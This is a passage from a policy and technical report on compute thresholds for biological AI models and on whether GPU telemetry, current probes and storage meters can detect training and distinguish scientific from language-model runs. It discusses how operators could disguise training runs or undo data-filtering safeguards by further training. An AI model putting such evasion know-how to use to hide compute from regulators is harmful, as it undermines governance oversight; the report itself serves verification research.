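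The word "sequence" creates another gap, because some protein-design tools learn from the positions of atoms and many drug-design tools learn from small molecules. Neither kind of data is obviously a biological sequence, but the models may be just as relevant to biological risk.

### Few biology models have safeguards

A mandatory threshold would be less necessary if developers already took precautions voluntarily. To find out how common such precautions are, Epoch AI searched three research databases for its 2026 study and found about 34,000 candidate papers. It used language models to select the relevant papers and extract details, which produced a list of 1,196 models. Researchers checked 72 notable models by hand, as well as every model that appeared to have a safeguard.

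Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data, blocking harmful outputs or restricting who can use the model. Developers had documented a risk assessment before release for 2.5% and had tested for dangerous abilities in 2.3%. Frontier language models account for much of the 3.2%, since about 95% of them had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models (roughly 17 out of more than 1,170). In an earlier, smaller dataset, Villalobos and Atanasov reported safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models.

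These percentages probably make the problem look worse than it is. Many of the models may have no plausible harmful use and so need no safeguards. Epoch AI counted only documented measures, and some developers may not have described theirs. The share of potentially dangerous models that lack safeguards would be a more useful figure, but the published totals don't give it.

The few existing safeguards may not be strong. About a third of the biology models with safeguards rely on filtered training data, and almost none screen requests or outputs during use. The training data for Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 left out certain viral sequences. But anyone can download these models, and a user with the missing data could train them further on it to restore at least some of the lost ability. Epoch AI did not assess how well any of the safeguards work.

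Villalobos and Atanasov also found that the most capable models tend to have more safeguards, which is a problem for a compute threshold. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would mostly cover large, well-known projects such as ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers have already considered misuse. Small models, which are the least likely to have safeguards, would fall below it.

### Is compute the right measure for biology?

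The main objection to a compute threshold for biological models is that data limit them more than compute does. Epoch AI, which takes this view, adds that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse. If so, a developer with a small model and unusually good data could be more concerning than one with a huge model trained on public sequences.

Protein sequences are plentiful, but more informative data is scarce. In 2024, Epoch AI counted about 7 billion protein sequences in public databases, roughly ten times as many as the leading models had used. The main public archive of laboratory-measured protein structures had only about 213,000 entries and was growing by 6.5% a year. Detailed knowledge of what proteins do also covers only a small part of the sequence data. A developer can easily use more compute to train on sequences, but can't use it to obtain missing laboratory measurements.

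The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, reaches a similar conclusion from interviews with experts. Its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) calls data "a critical bottleneck" and reports that tools built for one purpose still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. In one comparison, general DNA models were worse than specialized ones at predicting how active a gene is, though further training might close the gap. Large biological models still predict the effects of mutations in viruses poorly. This weakens the case for treating size as a warning sign, since the best tool for a given harmful task might be a small one.

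ESMC kept getting better at capturing protein structure as its developers added compute, so size matters for some abilities. A large model is also a starting point for many smaller ones, so a rule covering the few large base models could indirectly affect many others.

NTI expects the most important change over the next two to five years to come from systems that design a molecule, test it in an automated laboratory, retrain on the result and repeat. Each round of retraining could use very little compute, so a threshold on single runs would miss such a system. The system might also take years to reach a threshold on cumulative compute, even if the model was improving quickly.

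It is also uncertain how much danger any of these models adds. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill as well as a design. NTI describes a randomized trial in which language models gave novices no statistically significant help with hands-on laboratory work, though another study found that they helped substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. The trial tested language models available in mid-2025, which newer ones have far surpassed, and it didn't test protein or genome models. NTI also warns that automated laboratories may eventually remove the need for hands-on skill.

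A threshold of 10²³ FLOP is therefore a reasonable way for governments to keep track of the largest biology projects, especially if crossing it requires only a short report. But it is a poor test of which models are dangerous, and regulators would be wrong to treat models below it as safe.

### Controlling the data or the function

If data matter most, a rule could restrict the hazardous data, which are likely only a small part of the total. According to Epoch AI, about 97% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from cellular organisms and 2% from viruses, and only some of those viruses cause disease. A control on data about dangerous pathogens would not affect most biological training, whatever its size.

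Executive Order 14110 took a first step in this direction. Besides setting the compute threshold, it commissioned a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on the security implications of training AI models on government-held biological data, especially pathogen data. A November 2025 executive order launched a program to speed up science with AI. NTI notes that the order requires "uniform and stringent" processes for giving outside collaborators access to data, and suggests that even government-sponsored work in this area may not be open.

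Data controls come too late for data that is already public. Epoch AI found 38 models trained on data from GISAID, which collects influenza and coronavirus sequences, and developers share the training data for 46% of all the models in its database. Governments could more realistically control new measurements before copies spread. This would also hinder researchers who want to predict how a virus will evolve or design a vaccine against it, because they need much the same data as someone who wants to cause harm.

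A second alternative is to regulate models by what they do. Epoch AI sorts the models it tracks into nine categories, adapted from an index of risks from biological AI tools by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The categories include protein engineering, designing viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) and predicting a pathogen's properties. A regulator could require safety tests or restricted access for the most sensitive categories, even if the models took little compute to train. This would be difficult because the categories overlap, and developers often adapt a model built for one task to another.

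Some companies already control access voluntarily. They let customers use a biological design tool through a website but don't release the model itself, so they can see who is using it and refuse some requests. The drawback, according to NTI, is that outsiders know less about what private models can do.

Governments can also intervene after a model has produced a design. In February 2026, US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify their customers. The screening would apply however a design was made, so it wouldn't require knowing who trained which model. But the bill relies on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, and analysts cited by NTI warn that AI tools could produce harmful sequences that don't resemble known ones. Some current proposals would therefore screen sequences by their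 function.

### Chemistry, materials and weather

Neither Executive Order 14110 nor the Treasury rule sets a lower compute threshold for models of chemistry, materials or weather. The order mentions chemical and nuclear weapons among the dangers of dual-use models, but sets a separate threshold only for biological data. The Treasury rule covers weapons by intended use, so it prohibits investment in a Chinese company whose AI system is meant for designing chemical weapons, regardless of how much compute was used to train the system.

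That approach suits chemistry better than a compute threshold would. Drug-design models are common and often small, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many harmless projects. The largest known training runs for materials models probably used less than 10²² FLOP, and a special threshold for them would need evidence that larger runs are dangerous. The case for a special threshold is weakest for weather models, since it is hard to see how a better forecast would help anyone cause mass casualties.

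### What the chips would have to show

Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for computing clusters much too high for detecting training runs at its biological threshold of 10²³ operations. Owners had to report clusters with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster that fast could finish a 10²³-operation run in 17 minutes at peak speed. The 2,048 H100s used for Evo 2 had only about 2% of that speed, so cluster reports alone would not have revealed where the largest biology run took place.

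To enforce the biological threshold by monitoring chips, a regulator would have to track far smaller installations. About 100 H100s at 40% utilization can complete 10²³ FLOP in 29 days. Many universities and companies could rent or buy 100 chips, and most of these organizations would have nothing to do with biology.

The regulator would then need to know what data each run used. Under the 2023 order, a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP had to be reported if its data were mainly protein sequences, but not if they were mainly English text. Neither counting operations nor detecting training distinguishes the two cases. The regulator could enforce the rule by monitoring chips alone only if training on biological data left a recognizable physical trace. Otherwise, someone would have to inspect the data.

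## What training detectors measure and how well they work

Someone has to establish that chips are training a model before a regulator can ask what data the run used. Two studies from 2026 detected training with 97% to 98% accuracy, one using a GPU's own readings and the other using the current in its power cables. As far as the published workload lists show, the only models trained in these studies were language and image models, so how well a detector would work on a weather or protein model is still partly a guess.

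### From readings to a flag

A detector starts with readings taken at regular intervals. Rahman and Tajdari use nine counters that NVIDIA's management software provides on all its recent GPUs: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. They read the counters once a second, which doesn't noticeably slow the chip.

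The software then cuts the stream of readings into windows. For the main result these last 30 seconds, so each window contains 270 numbers. From those numbers the software calculates 166 features, or summary measures. Most are ordinary statistics, such as the average power draw or the spread of memory use. Others describe rhythm. One of these is autocorrelation, which measures how closely a signal resembles a delayed copy of itself:

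r(k) = Σ (x(t) − m)(x(t + k) − m) / Σ (x(t) − m)²,

where x(t) is the reading at second t, m the average over the window and k the delay in seconds. If power rises and falls every ten seconds, r(10) is high.

The features go into a classifier, here a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the window, such as whether the average power exceeds some value. An algorithm chooses the tests beforehand, using windows the researchers have labeled. The trees' combined results give a probability. Rahman and Tajdari's deployable version has two forests in sequence. The first separates AI from other work, and the second separates training from inference. They withhold the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from the second forest so that it can't memorize how much power a particular model draws.

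Finally, the user sets a threshold and flags every window whose probability of training exceeds it.

Detectors need this complexity because simpler rules fail, such as identifying training only by how much arithmetic a workload does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Rahman and Tajdari checked 286 configurations that weren't training, and 101 of them had ratios within training's range. Patterns over time distinguish training from other workloads much better.

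### What training leaves in the readings

The backward pass makes training use more energy per token than inference, but a detector can't identify training from energy alone. A chip could use as much energy running inference on three times as many tokens, and the detector has no token count to distinguish the two cases.

The optimizer update, a step that changes the parameters and does not occur in inference, leaves a more distinctive trace. The chip has to read and rewrite every parameter it is training but does little arithmetic on each, so its processors spend much of the time waiting for memory. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this shows up as a brief, deep dip in the current, which stays relatively flat during the forward and backward passes. They consider the update the most recognizable part of training.

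Training also needs more memory than inference. Besides the parameters, the chip must hold the gradient and, with most modern optimizers, running averages of past gradients. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter and inference takes two. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 112 gigabytes to train and 14 to run, not counting the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. Most of this memory stays occupied for the whole run, and Rahman and Tajdari's features include how soon memory use levels off.

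When many chips train one model, they alternate between computing and exchanging gradients, often about once a second, and the whole building's power draw can rise and fall with this cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method that tracks this cycle as its timing drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate, but all the data came from a simulated data center. They point out that the meter detects "a periodic schedule, not training itself". A conventional forecast at a weather center also repeats the same calculation and exchange of data at every time step, so if each step lasted about a second, the power draw might look like training.

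### How accurate the detectors are

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work. The researchers tested their detector only on windows from runs it had not learned from, and it classified 98.2% of them correctly. Its recall was 98.9% and its false-positive rate was 3.06%, the figures used in the earlier data-center example. These results draw on 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must cover most of the 421 runs of deliberately disguised training, although the researchers present them as a baseline for undisguised work.

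A false-positive rate of 3.06% would produce about 88 false alarms a day on a GPU that ran only inference, since a day contains 2,880 separate half-minute windows. The errors probably cluster in a few jobs that are hard to classify. A monitor can also wait for several suspicious windows before raising an alarm, as Kimpson (2026) does in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* when checking whether a GPU is running only the work its operator declared.

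The results most relevant to scientific training come from tests on hardware and workloads that were missing from the detector's examples. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one GPU model at a time and tested the detector on it, accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models and above 99% for the other. When they left out one type of ordinary workload at a time, average accuracy was 97.6%. This last result is encouraging, but many of the omitted workloads closely resembled others in the examples, and the detector could have done badly on a few types despite the high average.

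Software under the operator's control reads the counters, so a dishonest operator could report false values, and better statistics can't fix this. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore assume that hardware protects the readings from tampering.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured electrical current instead of using the counters. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a data-center GPU, and sampled the signal about 10 million times a second. Their main dataset has 930 five-second recordings. It covers 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, each recorded during inference and three forms of training, as well as 25 non-AI workloads. A two-stage random forest using 30 features classified the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for labeling every recording as training.

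The detector was tested only on language models it hadn't been trained on, so it couldn't succeed by recognizing a particular model. It also didn't need the full sampling rate. Nearly all the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy stayed above 92% even with only one sample in 256.

Two features of the experiment probably made the task easier than it would be in a data center. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, which a short recording of a slower run might miss. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not the word-by-word generation of answers that takes up much of a chatbot's time. However, each model used the same batch size for training and inference, so the detector could not rely on a difference in batch size. The researchers used only one chip, so it is unknown whether the result carries over to others.

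*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes tests that don't require trusting the GPU or its host computer. A verifier sends the GPU puzzles and times the answers. Some puzzles use the general-purpose circuits and others use the circuits for multiplying matrices, so a slow answer suggests that other work is competing for them. Another test fills much of the GPU's memory with random data and later requires a calculation that uses it. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of such data, the answer took at least 350 milliseconds longer if the data had moved to the host's main memory. Running a language model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out of the GPU's memory and visibly delayed the answer.

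These puzzles indicate how busy a GPU is, not whether it is training a model. The researchers ran them alongside language-model inference on two types of GPU and left measuring the rates of false positives and false negatives to future work. Training a protein model would presumably slow the puzzles down, but running a large simulation might too.

Deliberate disguise lowers detection in both studies that classify training, in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case to 43%.

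### The missing scientific models

Scientific computing appears in the test sets as simulation or basic numerical operations. Rahman and Tajdari's examples are fast Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies, and n-body simulations, which calculate the motion of many objects, such as stars, under each other's gravity.

| Study | Models in training | Scientific computing | Weather, protein or materials models in training |
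|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Language and image models, including ResNet, GPT-2 and BERT | 65 runs, labeled as non-AI work | None named |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 17 language models | Fourier transforms and matrix operations, labeled as non-AI work | None |
| *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* | None | None | None |

Gargiulo and Kulp list every model they used, and none is a scientific model. Rahman and Tajdari give only examples of the models in some categories, including the 180 runs of ordinary training. Those categories could conceivably include a scientific model, but they don't mention one or report separate results for one.

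Related datasets only partly fill the gap. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the power use of 18 GPU programs, including OpenFold, which predicts protein structures. But it measured OpenFold during inference, and its aim was to manage power rather than detect training.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published readings from 3,430 training jobs on a university supercomputer, each labeled with the model's architecture, or internal structure. Of these jobs, 72 trained SchNet or DimeNet, which chemists use to predict the properties of molecules. The collection has no inference or simulation jobs, so it can't be used to calculate a detector's false-positive rate.

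The two detection studies also label their recordings only as training, inference or other work. Their scores therefore would not measure whether a detector can tell one field from another, even if the test sets included protein models.

### Would a detector recognize scientific training?

Detectors developed on language models would probably also recognize the training of scientific models in most cases. A scientific model goes through the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update, and its optimizer uses memory in the same way. This is most likely to hold for biology models built like language models. EDEN has the same basic structure as Llama, and Gargiulo and Kulp's detector recognized training in language models that were new to it. Replacing words with nucleotides hardly changes the arithmetic, so it would be surprising if a detector that worked on Llama failed on EDEN.

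The case is weaker for models with a different structure. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) describes a test fitted only to power readings from training Llama models. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, looked similar to the Llama runs. BERT, an older language model, was near the test's boundary, and the image model ResNet-50 looked clearly different. The test was meant to recognize only language-model training, so rejecting ResNet-50 was correct, but the result shows that training runs can look different from one another and that a general detector may need examples of each major type.

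A training detector could plausibly miss FourCastNet 3, which relies partly on Fourier transforms adapted to a sphere. Both detection studies use Fourier transforms as examples of non-AI work, so a two-stage detector might mistake the model's training for a simulation at the first stage and never check whether it is training or inference. The likelihood depends on how much of each training step the transforms take up.

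Weather data could also change the readings. One global weather state with a million grid points and 50 variables takes about 200 megabytes at four bytes per value. A typical batch in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment was eight sequences of 512 tokens, or about 33 kilobytes at eight bytes per token. Moving thousands of times more data to the GPU would show in the traffic counters, and the GPU would sit idle between steps if the data arrived too slowly.

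Materials models might cause the opposite error. Many of them calculate the force on an atom from how the predicted energy changes as the atom moves, which requires a backward pass even after training. A detector that relied heavily on the backward pass could misclassify a long simulation with such a model as training. One that checked for the optimizer update should do better, because the simulation doesn't change the model's parameters.

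The hardware is another reason for caution. Both detection studies used only NVIDIA chips, and neither used more than eight GPUs. By contrast, FourCastNet 3 trained on as many as 1,024 GPUs, GraphCast trained on Google's TPUs, and the supercomputers behind AERIS and ORBIT-2 use Intel and AMD chips.

It is therefore reasonable to expect detectors to catch most scientific training, but not to assume that they would catch 98.9% of it. Researchers could test this by recording scientific models the way Gargiulo and Kulp recorded language models. Their main dataset has 40 five-second recordings of each model, so covering three scientific models would take only ten minutes of recording, plus setup time. An even quicker test could use the 72 molecular jobs in the MIT collection, whose readings include five of Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters. Researchers could refit Rahman and Tajdari's detector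 to those five and count how many of the jobs it recognizes as training.

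## Whether measurements can tell scientific from general-purpose training

Telling whether a detected training run is for a weather model or a chatbot takes further evidence. No published study seems to have directly tested whether measurements can provide it, so this section relies on how the models work and on studies of related problems. These suggest that measurements could identify many weather and materials runs if the operator is honest. Protein and DNA models are much harder to tell from language models, and an operator could easily fake most of the differences between scientific and general-purpose training.

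| | Weather | Materials | Proteins and DNA | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main operations | Matrix products, Fourier transforms or message passing | Message passing, often with extra derivatives for forces | Mostly matrix products, some convolutions | Mostly matrix products |
| Usual number format | 16-bit and 32-bit | Often 32-bit | 16-bit | 16-bit or shorter |
| Data read | Up to a gigabyte per weather state | Tens of bytes per atom | About one byte per token | Two to four bytes per token |
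| Output | Values on a grid | Energies and forces | About 20 amino acids or 4 nucleotides | Often more than 100,000 tokens |

### Size, duration and power level

Total compute is the easiest criterion to apply, but for now it separates scientific runs from language-model runs only above about 10²⁵ FLOP.

The duration of a training run adds little evidence of its type, because ordinary settings such as batch size change it so much. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, trained the image model ResNet twice on a server with eight H100s, with the same number of passes through the data. Training took 1,605 minutes with 512 images per batch but only 315 minutes with 4,096. Supercomputers also limit how long a job can run. Perlmutter, which ran one stage of FourCastNet 3's training, allows at most 48 hours, so a month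 of training would appear in its records as a series of shorter jobs.

Average power draw is no more reliable. Training ResNet with larger batches raised the server's median power draw from 4.68 to 6.26 kilowatts, while training a 13-billion-parameter language model drew 7.92 kilowatts. Changing the batch size therefore changed the power draw almost as much as switching from images to language. A stress test that only multiplied matrices drew 7.97 kilowatts, almost the same as the language model.

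### Number formats

Chips calculate faster when they use fewer bits for each number. Developers of language models mostly train in 16-bit or shorter formats, which run on tensor cores, circuits designed for multiplying matrices. The A100 chip peaks at 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit formats. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists its peak as 156 trillion in TF32, a shortened 32-bit format, and 19.5 trillion in full 32-bit.

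Protein and DNA models usually train in 16-bit formats too. Developers of materials models often prefer 32 bits, because small errors in the forces can build up over a long simulation. Weather models tend to combine the two.

None of the nine counters in Rahman and Tajdari's study shows the number format, but NVIDIA's data-center monitoring software has other counters that partly show it. Cankur, Austin and colleagues used these counters in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* to study 75,703 jobs that ran on Perlmutter in March 2025. About 44% used only the 64-bit circuits, which conventional simulations often need. Another 28% used tensor cores, and about two thirds of those also used the 64-bit circuits. Jobs that combined tensor cores with 32-bit circuits kept their GPUs busy much more steadily than the 64-bit jobs.

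These counters would help distinguish a conventional weather simulation from the training of a weather model. They are less useful for distinguishing two training runs, because the tensor-core counter gives a single figure for all formats. A protein model and a language model that both train in 16 bits would look the same.

Still, number format is the only criterion here that would take far more computing to fake. If a developer avoided the tensor cores to pass off a language model as a materials model, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization would take about 41,000 A100-years in full 32-bit arithmetic, compared with about 2,500 in 16-bit. A regulator could safely scrutinize runs that never use the tensor cores less closely, as long as the operator can't tamper with the counters. But few large scientific runs would benefit, since weather and biology models also use tensor cores, and materials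 researchers would have to give up a lot of speed to stay eligible.

### Types of operation

Language models spend most of their computation multiplying large matrices. FourCastNet 3 also relies on spherical transforms, which express a map of the globe as a sum of waves of different lengths. The Fourier part of these transforms does little arithmetic for each byte it moves, so memory speed tends to limit how fast it runs.

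GraphCast treats points on the globe as nodes in a network, and many materials models do the same with atoms. These models use message passing, in which every node collects information from its neighbors and updates its state in each round. The chip has to gather data from scattered places in memory before it can do the matrix products, which are usually smaller than those in a large language model.

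Materials models often need an extra derivative as well. If E is the energy a model predicts and rᵢ is the position of atom i, the force on that atom is

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ.

Training the model to predict forces correctly requires calculating how they would change with each parameter θ, which involves the second derivative ∂²E/∂θ∂rᵢ. Each training step therefore contains one backward pass to obtain the forces and a second, more complicated one to obtain the gradient. Language models need only one backward pass per training step. A sufficiently detailed power trace might show the difference.

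Some evidence suggests that a current probe can detect such differences. Kimpson fitted a detector to the current of a GPU while a language model generated text on it, which is limited by memory speed. The detector then flagged every window in which the same model was reading prompts, which is limited by arithmetic speed. However, these signatures drift. With a reference made from about four minutes of recordings, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the reference's own recording. Differences between scientific fields would have to be distinguishable from that drift.

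The larger problem is that a model's field doesn't determine its operations. Microsoft's weather model Aurora is built around a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The DNA model Evo 2 relies heavily on convolutions, which combine each position in a sequence with others at fixed distances. Developers often calculate long convolutions with Fourier transforms, so a Fourier transform could come from a DNA model as well as a weather model. Developers of materials models can also avoid the extra derivative by having the model output forces directly, though this makes the results somewhat less physically consistent.

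Jain and colleagues also found that a program's field was a poor guide to its behavior when they grouped GPU programs by their power use and their demands on processors and memory. Some programs from different fields behaved alike, while programs within one field could differ greatly. LSMS, a materials-physics program, left its GPU close to idle between bursts because only one step, matrix inversion, ran on it.

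An operator could also add operations on purpose to disguise the training. For example, running useless Fourier transforms between a language model's training steps would slow training somewhat but make the trace look more like a weather model's. It is unknown how much of this an operator could do before a detector raised an alarm.

### Memory and communication

GraphCast has about 37 million parameters. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, its parameters, gradients and optimizer state take up about 0.6 gigabytes during training, compared with 112 gigabytes for a language model with 7 billion parameters. GraphCast uses most of its memory to store intermediate results for points across the globe. Many materials models use memory in a similar way, but protein models are more like language models.

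The standard memory counter, though, shows only the total, not what the memory contains. The total can also mislead, because JAX, the Google software that GraphCast's developers used, reserves 75% of a GPU's memory at the start by default, whatever the model needs. The disguises Rahman and Tajdari tested included reserving memory in advance and minimizing its use. Developers also make similar changes for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a larger model on the same chip.

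Communication between chips is no better at separating protein models from language models. In the simplest arrangement, each chip processes part of a batch, and the chips combine their gradients after every step. If the model has P parameters and the batch contains B tokens, a 16-bit gradient takes 2P bytes and the step takes about 6PB FLOP. The ratio is

2P / 6PB = 1 / (3B).

The number of parameters cancels out, so gradient data per operation depends only on batch size. With batches of 4 million tokens, it is about 8 × 10⁻⁸ bytes per FLOP for both a protein model and a language model.

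Weather models can differ more. When a global map is too large for one chip, developers split it into regions, and the chips must also exchange data during the forward and backward passes. But developers of large language models split individual layers across chips, which also creates frequent traffic. Counters on the links between GPUs and meters on the network would measure the volume and timing of this traffic, but not whether it carried weather data or text.

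Developers can alter the measured pattern without changing what the model learns about. They can add up gradients over several batches before exchanging them, or divide the work differently among the same chips. An inspector who knew the typical pattern for weather models would have to update that knowledge as training software changed.

### Data read from storage

Storage traffic is a more promising way to recognize weather models. The comparison below is a calculation from published figures, not a measurement. GraphCast's grid has 721 × 1,440 points with 227 values at each, so one weather state takes

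721 × 1,440 × 227 × 4 bytes ≈ 0.94 gigabytes.

A token of text takes two to four bytes, and an amino acid or nucleotide can take one.

In the main part of GraphCast's training, its developers updated the parameters 300,000 times, using 32 examples each time. Each example contained two states as input and a third for the model to predict. This adds up to 28.8 million states, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ bytes. Dividing the bytes by the estimated training compute of 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP gives about 3 × 10⁻⁶ bytes per FLOP.

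That assumes the chips fetched every example from storage. If the host computers had enough memory to hold the whole dataset, they would need to read each state only once. The 39 years of training data, at four states a day, take up about 54 terabytes, so reading them once would lower the ratio to 6 × 10⁻⁹.

For a model that processes tokens, the ratio is roughly b / (6N), where b is the number of bytes per token and N is the number of parameters. The table assumes four bytes per token for language and one for biology. The figure for UMA is much rougher. It assumes 28 bytes per atom, for the element, position and force, and 300 times as much computation as the standard formula gives.

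| Model | Field | Bytes read per FLOP |
|---|---|---:|
| GraphCast, fetching every example | Weather | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| GraphCast, reading each state once | Weather | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| UMA, medium | Materials | Roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| OLMo 2, 13B | Language | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| ESMC, 6B | Proteins | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Evo 2, 40B | DNA | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | Language | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

Even on the lower estimate, GraphCast reads over 100 times as much data per operation as OLMo 2. The protein and DNA models fall between the two language models on this ratio, so storage traffic probably can't distinguish training a biology model from training a language model. Model size affects the ratio more than subject does, because a larger model does more arithmetic on every token.

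GraphCast would read about 350 megabytes a second per chip if it fetched every example from storage. Llama 3.1 405B, training on H100s at 40% utilization, would need about 650 bytes a second per chip. A meter on the storage system could easily detect that difference, and a cloud provider could install one without relying on the customer's software. The meter would have to count reads separately from writes, because saving a few copies of a large language model can involve as much data as its entire training text.

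The gap narrows for weather models that use more computation per example. FourCastNet 3 uses 72 values per grid point, so its 324,000 training states occupy about 100 terabytes. If a run of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP reads each state once, it reads 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ bytes per FLOP, only about 16 times OLMo 2's ratio. Developers could narrow the gap further through ordinary design choices, such as compressing the data or spacing grid points one degree apart instead of a quarter of a degree, which leaves about one sixteenth as many points.

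Heavy storage traffic wouldn't prove that a model forecasts the weather, because training a general-purpose model on video can also involve a lot of data. An operator training a language model could also fake the traffic by reading useless files. A single ordinary solid-state drive can supply 350 megabytes a second, so this would cost almost nothing. Storage traffic could help to classify jobs when operators are honest, but it would be a weak basis for an exemption that developers had a reason to claim falsely.

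### The size of the output layer

The clearest difference between a protein model and a language model is vocabulary size. A protein model predicts one of about 20 amino acids at each position, while many language models predict one of more than 100,000 tokens, and their last layer calculates a score for every token.

This second comparison is also a calculation from published model dimensions. If d is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token internally, and V is the size of the vocabulary, the output layer contains d × V parameters. Its share of the computation is about

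dV / N,

where N excludes the input table, because the model looks up its entries instead of multiplying by them.

Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the output layer accounts for about 7% of its computation. ESMC's largest model has a width of 2,560 and only 20 amino acids to predict, so the share is about 0.0009%, roughly 8,000 times smaller. The difference matters less in larger language models, because the rest of the model grows faster than the output layer. In Llama 3.1 405B, the output layer's share is about 0.5%.

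Readings taken once a second are unlikely to isolate the output layer's computation, which takes up only a brief part of each training step. A fast current probe might, because this layer adds one unusually large matrix product near the end of the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study by Maia and colleagues in which magnetic readings from a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of a neural network. Nobody seems to have used this method to measure vocabulary size during training.

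Memory use is another clue. At four bytes per score, the output scores for 8,192 tokens take about 4.2 gigabytes in Llama 3 8B and less than a megabyte in a protein model with 20 possible outputs. But developers can remove most of this peak in memory use by calculating the scores in smaller pieces.

A language model doesn't need a large vocabulary, because it can process text as individual bytes, of which there are only 256. An ordinary token of English text is around four bytes, so a simple byte-level model would have to process about four times as many tokens for the same text. Some designs avoid much of this extra processing by grouping the bytes internally. A developer could therefore build a language model whose output layer looks much like a DNA model's. Conversely, the developer of a protein model might have good reasons to use a larger vocabulary of common fragments.

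### Evidence from labeled jobs

The closest direct evidence comes from the labeled jobs in the MIT collection, which Tang and colleagues published in 2022. The jobs cover ten types of neural network, some in several versions, for a total of 26 classes. They include image models, BERT and four graph networks, among them the molecular models SchNet and DimeNet. The task was to identify a job's exact class from about one minute of data on seven GPU metrics, such as power draw, temperature and memory use.

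The best classifier, a random forest, was right 93.02% of the time on a minute from the middle of the job. No classifier exceeded about 83% on the first minute, possibly because many jobs start by loading and preparing data in similar ways. Always guessing the largest class would have been right only about 7% of the time, so ordinary telemetry clearly contains a lot of information about which network is running.

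In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) improved on this with the same jobs. They divided each complete recording into 100 or 1,000 windows and calculated the average or the spread of the readings in each. Accuracy rose above 95%, from a best of 90% using a short stretch of the recording. A regulator may therefore learn more by waiting until a run has finished than by deciding after a minute.

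These accuracies are weaker evidence about scientific training than they appear, because the four graph networks account for only 131 jobs, under 4% of the total. If each job counted once, a classifier could misclassify all 131 and still reach 96% accuracy. Neither paper reports separate results for SchNet or DimeNet, so it is unclear how often the classifiers confused molecular models with BERT or other models.

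The test was probably also easier than real use. Many jobs used several GPUs, each recorded separately, for a total of more than 17,000 recordings. Both studies appear to have divided these recordings at random instead of keeping each job together, so the classifiers could have trained on a recording from one GPU and been tested on a recording from another GPU in the same job. The researchers also ran the labeled jobs themselves, using common implementations. A classifier may therefore have learned the usual batch size for each network along with the effects of its architecture, and batch size can have a strong effect, as Latif and colleagues' ResNet measurements show.

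The labeled jobs are only a small part of the MIT collection. According to *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025), the whole dataset contains over two million traces from about nine months of work on the supercomputer. The logs also record how much data each job read and wrote, which the 2022 classifiers didn't use. Researchers could add scientific models to the labeled set and test whether storage traffic helps identify them, although the molecular models would be a poor substitute for weather models.

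More intrusive instruments can measure more. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used detailed performance counters that record what the GPU does in each small program, or kernel, that it runs. Rahman and Tajdari report that it identified inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy using 24 counters, and they describe it as separating families of inference work. The project's own code, sept-usc's *Wave*, has the more specific purpose of checking whether GPT-2, Llama and Qwen language models are consistent with a declared minimum or maximum size, based on the arithmetic and memory traffic of their layers.

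Wave therefore does not test any kind of training, scientific or general-purpose. But its method suggests how an inspector could distinguish a protein model from a language model. If the inspector can work out the dimensions of a matrix product from the counters, they could in principle tell whether the last layer has about 20 outputs, as in a protein model, or 128,000, as in a language model. Wave's tests also include an operator who splits layers into smaller operations to hide a model's size, and the same technique might hide a large vocabulary.

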